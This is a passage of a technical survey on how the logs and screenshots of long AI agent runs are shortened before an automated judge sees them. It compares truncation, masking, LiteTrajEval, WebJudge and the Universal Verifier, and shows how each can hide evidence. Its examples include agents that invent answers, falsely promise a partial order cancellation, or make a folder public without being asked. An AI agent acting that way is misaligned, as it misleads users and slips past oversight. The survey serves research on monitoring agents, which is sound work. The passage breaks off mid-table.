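Software that runs agents often cuts individual tool outputs in this way before any judge sees the log. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examines nearly 5,000 coding runs in which the software kept only the first and last 5,000 characters of any command output longer than 10,000. The software made 598 cuts, in about 5% of the runs, and 135 of them shortened the view of a file that the reference solution edits. In another collection, CoderForge, 203 of 500 runs contained shortened views of files, and 115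 of those runs shortened a file that the reference solution edits. A judge that reads the "full" transcript of such a run sees only what the agent saw. That is a fair basis for judging whether the agent decided sensibly, but it may be too little to check whether the code is right.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much plain truncation lowers performance. Its method for finding the critical error in a failed run compresses the history at several levels of detail. Replacing that compression with plain truncation lowered the average score on two benchmarks by 21 percentage points, while removing two other components, one at a time, lowered it by 5 and 7 points. This compares two ways of shortening a run, so it doesn't show how either compares with using the full record. Finding an error is also harder than deciding whether the run succeeded, so the loss in verdict accuracy could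 be smaller.

### Sampling at regular intervals

Keeping every $n$-th step covers the whole run thinly. If the evidence is visible for $k$ consecutive steps and the starting point is random, the chance of catching at least one of them is

$$\min(1, k/n).$$

If the evidence is in two adjacent screenshots, keeping every fifth step from a random start has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. Keeping every second step would always include one, but those 75 steps take 285,000 tokens. A rule that always starts at step 1 keeps steps 61 and 66, so the judge would miss the public folder every time it read the run. Wang and colleagues' phone study used 48 evenly spaced screenshots, which would include the evidence about 64% of the time in a run of this length.

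Sampling catches lasting states more reliably than brief events. A wrong total that stays on screen for 40 steps is certain to appear in the sample, but a warning that the agent dismisses at once has a one-in-five chance of appearing. Sampling also separates actions from their results. If the sample contains step 63 but not step 62, it shows a public folder without the click that made it public, and the judge may treat the folder as public from the start.

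### Masking old tool outputs

Masking keeps the agent's reasoning and actions from every step but replaces older tool outputs with a short note that some lines are missing. This removes most of the text in a coding agent's transcript. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. The rule's one setting is its window, the number of recent outputs that stay intact. Agents already used this rule to manage their own memory while working. The coding agent SWE-agent, for example, usually showed its model the last five outputs and collapsed the older ones (*SWE-bench Multimodal*, 2024).

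Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether it is worth the extra cost to have a model summarize the older turns instead. They ran SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that check the solution, and allowed up to 250 turns. One version kept the full history, one masked all but the last ten outputs, and one summarized 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten unchanged. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

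| Agent's model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

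Masking cut the cost by about half in four of the five configurations and solved about as many issues as summaries did. In the last row, both methods solved significantly fewer issues than the full history, and summaries did worse than masking. The right window also depends on the agent software. On OpenHands, another coding agent, a window of ten turns performed much worse, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers widened the window to 58. They suspect this is because OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history while SWE-agent deletes them, so ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful information.

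The results show that agents can often finish a task without their old tool outputs, but this is weak evidence that a judge could do without them. An agent can reopen an old file, while a direct judge has only its input. The agent also read every output in full when it arrived and could note down what seemed important before the output was masked. If the agent misread an output, its notes will omit that point or get it wrong, and the judge needs to see that output more than any other.

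An agent can also work with less knowledge of the past. To finish the invented task, it only needs to know the remaining invoices and the totals, and the public folder doesn't affect that work. Solve rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the tests check the finished code and can miss side effects.

After masking, a judge of the invented run can see that the agent clicked a screen position in step 62, but can't see screenshot 63, which shows what the click did. The judge would need the last 88 outputs to see it, and only the last 44 would fit in the rest of the 200,000-token window.

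Masking also makes the agent's own account a larger share of what the judge reads. In the invented run, the agent's reasoning and actions are 8% of the full record and 56% of the masked one. This is a concern because *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that trained judges of coding runs already rely heavily on the agent's stated thoughts, even though the final code change determines whether the run succeeded. In one failed run that such a judge accepted, the passages it attended to most were disproportionately the agent's thoughts. If other judges do the same, masking will make them too lenient toward agents that are confident but wrong.

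Testing this would require changing only what the judge sees. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) describes such a design. One condition hides a block of steps containing at least one complete tool call and its result, and a matching condition restores it. The run, its outcome and its label stay the same in both. The same comparison would work for masked outputs.

### Removing repeats and capping each step: LiteTrajEval

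One rule keeps the first copy of any repeated text and replaces later copies with a pointer. This is fairly safe when the copies are identical but riskier when they are nearly identical, because two versions of a spreadsheet can differ by one digit and that digit can be the error. Another rule caps the length of each step, which keeps every step but cuts off anything past the cap, such as the one failing test at line 900 of a log.

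*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines both rules in a system called LiteTrajEval. It gives a judge at most 50,000 characters of a run and asks in a single call what went wrong. As a one-time preparation for each kind of work, the system collects outputs from past runs, replaces changeable parts such as timestamps and ID numbers with standard text, and groups nearly identical outputs. A language model then writes patterns that mark an output as a warning or an error. Any output that matches no pattern counts as ok.

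After that, shortening a run takes no model at all:

1. Convert the log to a common format with the task, the final answer and the steps in order. Each step has a type, an input, an output and a status (ok, warning or error).
2. Shorten tool outputs according to their format, for example by rewriting structured data in a more compact notation.
3. Go through the run in order and replace text that repeats an earlier output, exactly or almost exactly, with a marker that refers to the earlier copy. The step's input, type and status stay.
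4. Set a minimum length for each output. If $\ell_i$ is the length of output $i$ after the first three steps and $\tau_i$ is its status, the minimum is $m_i = \min(\ell_i, M_{\tau_i})$, with $M_{\text{ok}} < M_{\text{warning}} < M_{\text{error}}$.
5. If the run is over budget, shorten the ok outputs, starting with the longest. Bring the longest ones down evenly toward the length of the next longest, or to their minimum, and repeat. Touch the warnings only when every ok output is at its minimum, and the errors only after the warnings.
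6. Choose which passages of a shortened output to keep, one at a time, by the formula below.
7. If the run is still too long with every output at its minimum, cut the whole text to the limit.

The choice of passages in step 6 follows a standard method called maximal marginal relevance. From the passages $U_i$ of an output, of which $S_i$ are already chosen, the next one is

$$u^* = \arg\max_{u \in U_i \setminus S_i} \left[ \lambda \, \text{sim}(u, a_i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{v \in S_i} \text{sim}(u, v) \right]$$

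Here $a_i$ is a text built from the task and the step's input, and sim measures similarity. A passage scores well if it resembles the task or the step's input and doesn't repeat what the judge will already see. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two criteria.

Suppose three ok outputs have 9,000, 6,000 and 2,000 characters, an error has 5,000, and there is room for 15,000. The rule cuts the longest output to 6,000, then cuts the two longest to 4,000 each, and everything fits. The short output and the error stay whole. This works well when a few outputs are huge and the rest are small. Phan and colleagues found that pattern in their company's use, where a small number of log queries accounted for most of the savings.

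At roughly four characters a token, the invented run's reasoning and actions alone come to 180,000 characters, more than three times the budget. What the judge sees would probably depend on the cut in step 7, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which part of the text that cut removes.

Phan and colleagues tested LiteTrajEval on 73 failed runs: 44 from Magentic-One, a team of general-purpose agents, and 29 from a simulated retail help desk. They compared it with AgentRx, a method that makes several model calls per run. The score is the share of human-marked failures that the method located to within three steps, counting only runs in which it reported a problem. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both methods, LiteTrajEval scored 83.1% on Magentic-One and 82.1% on retail, while AgentRx scored 45.4% and 59.2%. Judging all the runs cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx.

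These are good results for the price, but they show little about the effect of the compression. The average retail run had 35,870 characters and would have fit the budget uncut, while the average Magentic-One run had 82,607 and lost roughly two fifths of its length. The score also has no penalty for extra guesses, which favors a judge that lists several steps. Above all, Phan and colleagues didn't give the same judge the uncut runs or switch off the parts of the algorithm one by one, so we don't know how much the minimum lengths or the removal of repeats contributed.

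### Failures that raise no error message

The only ablation Phan and colleagues report removes the judge and uses the status patterns alone. The patterns flagged 25 of the 44 failed Magentic-One runs and 9 of the 29 failed retail runs. In the other 39 failed runs, more than half, the patterns found no warnings or errors. Every output in those runs therefore had the lowest minimum length, including any output that showed the failure.

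With GPT-5-mini, the judge missed only one Magentic-One run and three retail runs, so it must still have flagged at least 35 of the 39 runs without an error signal. But every run in the test had failed, so a judge that always names some step would have scored 100%. The share it flagged is therefore an upper limit on the share of these 39 failures it actually recognized.

In one retail case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of an order. The agent said this was possible, then called a tool that canceled the whole order. The tool worked correctly and returned no error. LiteTrajEval's judge identified both the false promise and the tool call because the evidence was in the agent's message and the tool's name, short pieces of text that the compression largely preserves.

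In longer runs, two parts of the algorithm could make such failures harder to catch. It sets minimum lengths for outputs with visible errors, but many of these errors are harmless because the agent recovers from them, and others are only late consequences of a quiet mistake. It also favors passages that resemble the task, so it tends to drop signs of a side effect. In the invented run, a line about folder permissions would score low against a task about invoices and totals.

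Whether this evidence survives depends largely on how the log records actions. If the agent had shared the folder through a tool call with "public" among its arguments, that word would be part of the step's input and would survive every cut except possibly the last. A click recorded as a screen position doesn't show that the folder was made public. A higher minimum for actions such as sharing, deleting and paying, whether or not they return an error, would protect some of this evidence if the software can recognize those actions.

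### Input limits in trained verifiers

Some developers train models specifically to judge coding runs. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of input limits for such models. Its verifier reads a run and estimates the probability that the run solved the issue. An agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, the researchers selected the attempt that the verifier scored highest, then counted how many of the selected attempts were correct.

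| Input limit (tokens) | Runs the verifier could score | Issues solved by the chosen run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The verifier scores only whole runs. A run over the limit gets no score and drops out of the selection, so this does not measure the harm done by truncation. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, hardly any run gets a score, and the result is about the same as a single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max (67.0%), apparently the agent in this test. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from having more runs to choose from, as Shum and colleagues argue.

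The last row is harder to explain that way. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens adds only about 80 of the 16,000 runs, yet the verifier picks a correct run for seven more issues. Long runs may be concentrated in hard issues where few attempts succeed, or the difference may be noise. The share of correct picks is also an imperfect measure of accuracy on individual runs. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved the agent's results almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one was clearly better at ranking successful runs above failed ones.

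Three of the four earlier verifiers they list had limits of 32,000 tokens, and the fourth had a limit of 76,000. Discarding long runs is common in training too. *MedAgentGym* (2025) describes a verifier for biomedical coding trained only on runs that fit in 32,000 tokens. Truncating long runs instead may also cause problems, judging by research on training the agents themselves. *SERA* (2026), which calls truncation "popular but understudied," finds that truncated runs that lost only a little were much better training data than truncated runs chosen at random.

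In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier after removing every run that exceeded 64,000 tokens or contained no submitted code change, which was 16% of their data. Training raised the verifier's accuracy from 57% to 78% on 43,445 test runs. It accepted 85% of the successful runs and rejected 64% of the failed ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. The same filter was applied to the test runs, so these figures cover only runs that passed it. The paper mentions a newer benchmark, LoLBench, whose runs take 53 to 532 turns and average millions of tokens. A verifier with a 64,000-token limit would have to discard nearly all of a typical LoLBench run or leave it unjudged.

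## Choosing which screenshots the judge sees

A long log still makes some sense with its middle cut out, but a screenshot has no lines to cut. Whoever prepares a run for the judge can keep a screenshot, discard it, shrink it or replace it with text. Rules for finding repeated text also work less well on screenshots, because two screenshots of the same page can differ in thousands of pixels when an advertisement changes, while screenshots of a private folder and a public one may differ by a single word.

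Agents usually record a screenshot at every step, even when nothing happens, so many screenshots are nearly identical. In the invented run, the 150 screenshots take 225,000 tokens, about 40% of the record, and would exceed a 200,000-token context window even without any text.

Adding images can also make a judge less accurate. In a test in *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o compared two web agents on each of 25 tasks. It agreed with people 79% of the time when it read only the text record, 68% when it also received animated recordings of the screen, and 48% with the recordings alone. It reported more confidence with the recordings alone, despite the lower agreement. The drop from 79% to 68% is only about three verdicts and could be chance, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

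### The final screenshot, or the last few

The simplest approach is to show the judge only the last screenshot. Pan and colleagues (2024) built a judge, called Autonomous Evaluation in later comparisons, that sees this screenshot and the agent's actions. They also built a version that reads a caption of the image. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the screenshot version on Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six agents attempted the tasks, and at least two annotators judged each run, with a third settling disagreements. With GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched the human verdicts on 79.4% of runs on average.

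That average combines agents with very different results. Agreement was 85.0% for Agent-E, which could take at most 25 steps, and 71.7% for OpenAI's Operator, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. Run length is the obvious explanation, but the screenshots also differed. Agent-E captured the whole page, while Operator captured only the visible part, so Agent-E's last screenshot showed more.

The next option is to keep several of the latest screenshots. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4V the task, the agent's final answer and the last $k$ screenshots, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. In 85.3% of cases, its verdict matched that of people who saw every screenshot and action. But the evaluator had little to leave out, because the agent could take no more than 15 steps, in a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels. By Anthropic's formula, each screenshot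 of that size takes 1,036 tokens, so even the longest run's images come to about 15,500.

Later users kept the method and applied it to longer runs. The version that Rosset and colleagues describe gives the judge every screenshot if the number is within a limit, and otherwise only the last 30 by default. In the invented run, the judge would see screenshots 121 to 150, which start almost 60 steps after the sharing panel closed.

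The evaluator also reads the agent's answer, which can contain false claims, but not its list of actions. Xue and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars near a town in Michigan and presented cars in Wisconsin and California as if they met the request. They found that invented answers like this were a main reason the evaluator accepted failed runs on their benchmark.

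The WebVoyager evaluator's performance depends heavily on the tasks. In *TeleGen* (2026), a study of AI-generated web applications, one annotator reviewed 30 runs that the evaluator had accepted and 30 that it had rejected, without seeing its verdicts. The annotator agreed with 54 of the 60 verdicts, for a kappa of 0.80. On WebVoyager's own tasks, *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) reports that a language-model judge matched the majority of three annotators on 92% to 94% of runs. Those tasks are fairly easy. Xue and colleagues' simple agent, which searched Google and opened a result, solved 51% of a sample of them but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. On 106 Online-Mind2Web runs, Rosset and colleagues found that the WebVoyager evaluator with GPT-4o accepted 60% of the failures and had a kappa of just 0.13.

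Even the good *TeleGen* result looks weaker when expressed as error rates. The evaluator accepted 493 runs and rejected 154. If the error shares in the sample hold for all of these runs, about 33 acceptances and 21 rejections were wrong, which gives a false negative rate of about 4% and a false positive rate of about 20%. The false positive rate is based on only two wrong acceptances in the sample, so it could easily be half or double that.

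### WebJudge

Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge to keep the important screenshots from the middle of a run without passing on all of them. It works in three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, the requirements that the task explicitly states. For words such as "cheapest" or "latest," the key point is that the agent must sort or filter the results accordingly.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, together with the task and the key points. It describes the image, explains whether it shows a necessary step or essential evidence, and gives it a relevance score from 1 to 5.
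3. The model gives a verdict from the task, the key points, the full list of actions, the selected screenshots and the reasons it gave for selecting them. It doesn't see the agent's final answer.

If $r_j$ is the score of screenshot $i_j$, the judge receives

$$\{\, i_j : r_j \ge \delta \,\}, \qquad \delta = 3.$$

Accounts conflict on how many screenshots can pass this filter. Xue and colleagues specify the threshold but no maximum. Rosset and colleagues attribute a cap of 5 to WebJudge in one place and of roughly 30 to 50 in another. For a long run with no cap, a lenient scorer could keep 100 of the invented run's 150 screenshots and recreate the overload that the method is meant to prevent. With a cap of 5, the selection would depend almost entirely on how the software ranks screenshots with similar scores. Anyone comparing WebJudge results should check which limit the software applied.

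Selecting screenshots takes one call per screenshot, and the key points and the verdict take one call each, so the invented run needs 152 calls. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to do the selection. It still reads every screenshot, but the larger model makes only two calls.

The table shows how often each method agreed with people. The last three rows come from *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reran the methods on its own benchmark of tasks on 800 websites.

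| Judge model | Benchmark | Final screenshot | WebVoyager's evaluator | WebJudge |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Online-Mind2Web | 79.4% | 73.9% | 83.6% |
| o4-mini | Online-Mind2Web | 79.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | WebRetriever | 66.9% | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| o4-mini | WebRetriever | 70.3% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | WebRetriever | 75.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |

WebJudge leads in every row, beating an evaluator that sees only the final screenshot by 4 to 6 points. Its lead over WebVoyager's evaluator, which sees many screenshots, narrows on WebRetriever from 6.0 points with GPT-4o to 3.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across the three models, WebVoyager's evaluator also goes from slightly worse than the final-screenshot evaluator to slightly better. We'd expect this if newer models overlook less in a large set of images, but the differences are small.

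The agreement figures look better than they are, because most of the runs failed. On Online-Mind2Web, people judged 39% of runs successful, averaged over the six agents, so a judge that rejected every run would agree with them 61% of the time. On WebRetriever, the five agents in the comparison succeeded in 22% of runs without a manual for the website and 30% with one. Rejecting every run there would give between 70% and 78% agreement, more than either the final-screenshot method or WebVoyager's evaluator achieved with GPT-4o.

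The direction of WebJudge's errors depends on the model behind it. On Online-Mind2Web, it overestimated all six agents' success rates with GPT-4o and underestimated all six with o4-mini. On AgentRewardBench, 82.0% of the runs that the o4-mini version accepted were successful, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier language-model judge. But it accepted only 47.8% of the successful runs, while the GPT-4o version accepted 71.2%. Using the o4-mini version to collect training data would therefore give a cleaner set but discard more than half of the successful runs. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for WebJudge's verdicts and human verdicts.

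Xue and colleagues also grouped Operator's runs by length. As runs got longer, agreement with people fell markedly for the final-screenshot method and WebVoyager's evaluator, while WebJudge's stayed relatively high at up to 80 steps. This is the most direct evidence that selecting screenshots helps with long runs, but it comes from one agent. Operator's failed runs also had nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, so the longer groups probably contain more failures, and a strict judge would agree with people often on those groups whichever screenshots it saw.

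It's also hard to tell how much of WebJudge's lead comes from selection because, unlike WebVoyager's evaluator, it also uses key points and the list of actions and leaves out the agent's answer. One comparison changes only the screenshot stage. Replacing o4-mini with WebJudge-7B in that stage, while keeping o4-mini for the other two, raised agreement from 85.7% to 87.0%. Agreement also rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points for the three agents whose runs Xue and colleagues had kept out of the training data. A small trained model can evidently select screenshots about as well as a much larger general one, but the comparison doesn't show how much worse the judge would do with no selection.

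### Selecting for each criterion

When the number of kept screenshots is limited, choosing them by a single relevance score can leave out evidence for part of the task. In the invented run, dozens of screenshots might show invoices in the folder and only a few might show the totals in the spreadsheet. If the invoice screenshots all score well, they can fill the limit, and the judge then has no visual evidence for half of the task.

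The judge that Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research built in April 2026, the Universal Verifier, avoids this by giving each criterion its own screenshots. The parts that bear on screenshots work as follows:

1. A model writes a rubric of $N$ criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run, so that it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did.
2. A model scores each screenshot against all the criteria in one call. For a run of $T$ steps there are $T+1$ screenshots, counting the one from before the first action, so the scores form a relevance matrix $\mathbf{R}$ with $T+1$ rows and $N$ columns.
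3. For each criterion $c_i$, the software keeps the $k$ screenshots with the highest scores in column $i$.
4. A model examines each kept screenshot and writes down the evidence it contains about the criterion.
5. A model checks the rubric's assumptions against this evidence. For example, it removes a criterion that applies only if a flight exists when no such flight exists.
6. A model scores the whole rubric again using the evidence. It has already scored the rubric once from the list of actions alone, and differences between the two can expose claims that the agent made up.
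7. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric didn't anticipate.
8. A final call decides whether the run succeeded.

In one example, the task is to find the best men's face wash according to a magazine and buy it on Amazon. Screenshot 9 scores 10 for identifying the product, 0 for finding it on Amazon and 0 for progress toward the purchase. Screenshot 13 scores 0, 6 and 10 on the same criteria. High scores tend to shift from the first criterion to the last as a run goes on, because in most runs the agent works through the requirements roughly in order.

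Two more rules favor late screenshots. If a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the software can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. When scores are tied, the software chooses the later screenshot because it probably shows a more current state. This makes sense for the invoice totals because an early screenshot may show a number that the agent later corrected.

This procedure can catch errors that a fixed window of recent screenshots would miss. In one run, the agent had to look up the main applications of an image-captioning model and how it compared with others. It reported a 6.2% improvement on a standard score, but the abstract it had opened earlier gave 2.8%. Someone reading only the answer would have little reason to doubt the number, and the final screen might not show the abstract.

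Selection reduces what the later calls must read, but a model still has to look at every screenshot once, so the whole process takes many calls. Judging a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, with at most five screenshots selected for each criterion, took 65 calls. With two criteria, the invented run would take up to 168, of which 150 only score screenshots. The scoring calls can run in parallel on a cheaper model, and each contains at most one image, so they fit in the context window however long the run is.

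### Results on CUAVerifierBench

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labeled runs. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and annotators hired through Browserbase labeled the other 106, which are runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. Microsoft's Fara-7B agent produced all the runs. The table shows agreement on whether the run succeeded, with the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR).

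| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 runs | FPR | FNR | Kappa, 106 runs | FPR | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

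The Universal Verifier accepts very few failed runs, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. On the 106 runs, its lead is smaller by balanced accuracy than by kappa. Its balanced accuracy is 80.5%, against 77.0% for WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-5.2, while its kappa is 0.58 against 0.36. The rates in the table imply that only about one run in six succeeded. With so many failures, false acceptances lower kappa a lot, and the Universal Verifier makes few of them. On the 140 runs, it leads clearly by both measures, with a balanced accuracy of 83.5% against 73% for the best older method.

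Neither set is an independent test of the verifier. The expert who designed it checked agreement on the 140 runs while improving it over 32 experiments, so the design may partly fit those runs. Annotators gave the labels for the other 106 runs after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against their earlier labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted. That kappa is well below the one between annotators, so the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other only if we use the later labels.

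At least some of the verdicts that annotators changed were real corrections. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and an annotator first trusted the run because the agent had set the right filters. The verifier flagged a cheaper car in the filtered results. But Rosset and colleagues also scored the older judges against the later labels. Whenever an annotator changed a verdict to failure after reading the verifier's reasons, the run became a false positive for any older judge that had accepted it. They don't report the older judges' scores against the blind labels, which would be the fairer comparison.

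### How much the choice of screenshots contributes

Even after the older judges were upgraded to GPT-5.2, their kappa remained well below the Universal Verifier's, so the model doesn't fully explain the verifier's advantage. Rosset and colleagues attribute that advantage to the way it scores screenshots, but the reruns can't isolate this cause because the verifier also differs from the older judges in its rubric, double scoring, search for side effects and final decision step.

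Their explanations of the gain also differ. They attribute about half of the improvement in kappa during development to better rubrics, an estimate they call anecdotal. In their appendix, they credit the division into criteria, the double scoring and the structured final decision, but don't mention screenshot selection.

The appendix contains no experiment that changes only which screenshots the verifier keeps. Its ablations swap the language model instead, on the same 140 runs. These do allow a comparison of whole methods on the same model:

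| Model | Older judge | Kappa | FPR | Universal Verifier's kappa | FPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager's evaluator | 0.31 | 45% | 0.53 | 36% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 0.44 | 22% | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager's evaluator | 0.43 | 10% | 0.68 | 0% |

(The last kappa is higher than the 0.64 in the main results. Rosset and colleagues found that kappa could range from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.)

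The full method raises kappa by about 0.15 to 0.25 on each of the three models. But the near-zero false positive rate depends on using GPT-5.2. With GPT-4o, the same procedure accepts more than a third of the failed runs. Rosset and colleagues say the gains come from the design rather than the model, which is a fair summary of the kappa results but poorly describes the false positive rate, the result they emphasize most.

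The effects of the rubric and the selection would be difficult to separate even with more experiments, because the verifier selects screenshots for each criterion in the rubric. An early version of the rubric for a task about concerts and songs awarded points for ticket prices and web links that the user hadn't asked for. The verifier would keep some screenshots just for criteria like these. If a rubric leaves out a real requirement, the verifier selects no screenshots for it. A better rubric therefore improves the selection too, and some of the gain is due to both.

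A direct test would keep the rubric, prompts and model the same and vary only which screenshots reach the evidence step. It could compare the top $k$ for each criterion with the same number of recent screenshots, the same number chosen at random, and the full set. If random screenshots did almost as well as the top $k$, the 150 scoring calls would add little.

*EVIDENT* (2026) comes closest to a controlled result, though it tests extracting evidence from screenshots rather than selecting which ones to show. The judge model and the runs stayed fixed, and only the form of the input changed. The judge agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when it received the screenshots directly, and 89% to 97% when an earlier step had extracted the evidence from them. The improvement appeared in short runs as well as long ones, so too many images can't be the only problem. A judge that has to read the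 screens and assess the task in the same call seems to do both worse. For the same reason, some of the Universal Verifier's gain may come from its evidence step, regardless of which screenshots that step examines.

### Changes that the task never mentioned

Rosset and colleagues intend their verifier to miss no relevant screenshot evidence. But in both WebJudge and the Universal Verifier, a screenshot counts as relevant when it bears on what the task asked for, so neither specifically selects for evidence of side effects.

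Suppose the rubric for the invented run has two criteria, that every invoice is in the shared folder and that the spreadsheet has the right totals. With $k = 5$, the Universal Verifier keeps at most 10 of the 150 screenshots. A late view of the full folder would get a 10 on the first criterion. Screenshots 62 and 63 show a sharing panel over a partly filled folder and might get a 3. Since another screenshot scores above 7, the software can ignore both right away. They would probably not be kept anyway, because dozens of later views of the folder are better evidence that the invoices are there.

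WebJudge might do better on this run. It keeps every screenshot that the model scores 3 or higher out of 5, under instructions not to dismiss partly relevant images outright, so it could keep one showing the sharing panel for the right folder. But the instructions for the verdict focus on whether the agent met the key points, used the right filters and submitted what it had to. A judge that follows them could see the word "public" and still accept the run.

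Both methods also score each screenshot by itself, which hides the change from private to public, as sampling at intervals does. To recognize the change, the scorer would need the previous screenshot and the action between the two screenshots.

The Universal Verifier's separate pass for side effects is meant to catch such cases, but Rosset and colleagues don't specify which screenshots it receives. If it gets the list of actions and the 10 kept screenshots, it will miss the public folder, since the list shows that action only as a click at a screen position. If it gets all 150 screenshots at once, it has to search through the crowded input that the selection was meant to avoid.

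Their example of a success is an easier case than the invented agent's. The task was to compare shipping options for a car part on Amazon and AutoZone by checking the product pages, and the agent also put the part in the cart. That change happened on a page the task named, so selecting screenshots by relevance would tend to keep the ones around it. The invented agent's change is in a panel that the task doesn't refer to.

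The benchmark results also don't show how often the pass works. When Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier on larger sets of runs, it reported at most 2 side effects (unrequested changes) per 100 runs, compared with 40 to 108 false or invented claims. At the rates it reported for Fara-7B, the 246 labeled runs would contain about two side effects, and missing both would hardly change a verifier's kappa. The low rate may mean that side effects are rare in these tasks, which mostly involve finding information and products, or that the verifier overlooks them.

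One option is to add a column to the relevance matrix for lasting changes that the task didn't request, which would reserve $k$ places for suspicious screens. This would need no extra scoring calls, because the verifier already scores each screenshot against every criterion in one call. In the invented run, the column would work only if the scorer recognized a sharing panel as a possible change. Another option is to let the judge open screenshots on demand, though it would still need a reason to open the one from step 62.

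Evidence of a change may also exist outside the screenshots. Dong and colleagues built a judge called NavEval that sees only the final screenshot, along with the list of actions, the pages visited and the requests the browser sent to the website. Fixed rules first remove requests to other sites and strip random or irrelevant fields from the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, NavEval agreed with people on 91.2% of WebRetriever runs, 10 percentage points more than WebJudge on the same model. Many of those tasks depend on setting filters correctly, and the requests list the exact filters chosen.

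On Online-Mind2Web, NavEval's agreement was 97.0% for three agents. That is surprisingly high, given that the Browserbase annotators agreed with each other on about 80% of their runs from the same benchmark. The result needs an independent check. The approach is promising for the invented run because the browser must have sent the new setting to the server when the agent made the folder public. NavEval's judge could read that setting without seeing screenshot 63, unless the filtering rules discarded it as irrelevant to a task about invoices.

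## Replacing screenshots with text descriptions

After selection, each remaining screenshot still takes as many tokens as before. A text description of the same screen can take far fewer, and it lets a model that can't read images act as the judge. At an assumed 100 tokens each, descriptions of all 150 screens in the invented run would take 15,000 tokens, compared with 225,000 for the images. However, the judge then depends on another model, the describer, to include the important details and describe them correctly.

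Describers write captions, which cover a single screen, and change descriptions, which cover an action and are based on the screens before and after it. *UI-TARS* (2025) uses both to train a model that operates computers, because even a detailed caption of a whole interface doesn't capture subtle effects such as the press of a tiny button.

### Captions of single screens

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built a caption version of their final-screenshot judge. The open-weight vision models of the time, which anyone could download and run, described screenshots poorly, so the researchers trained their own captioner:

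1. They collected 1,263 screenshots of websites, Android phones and iPhones.
2. GPT-4V described each one, under instructions to miss nothing and not to paraphrase. The researchers fixed or discarded descriptions with apparent errors.
3. They fine-tuned an open-weight vision model, Qwen-VL-chat, on the screenshots and descriptions.
4. In training and in use, they also gave the captioner the text that character-recognition software found in the image, so that it would invent less.

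The captioner did not receive the user's instruction. When it was given the instruction in a test, it more often described things that would have been relevant to the task but weren't on the screen.

A text-only judge then received the instruction, the list of actions and the caption of the last screen. Initial tests suggested that adding earlier screens didn't help, probably because the models handled long inputs badly. The table shows how often each judge agreed with WebArena's test scripts on web tasks and with people on Android tasks.

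| Judge | Input | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---:|---:|
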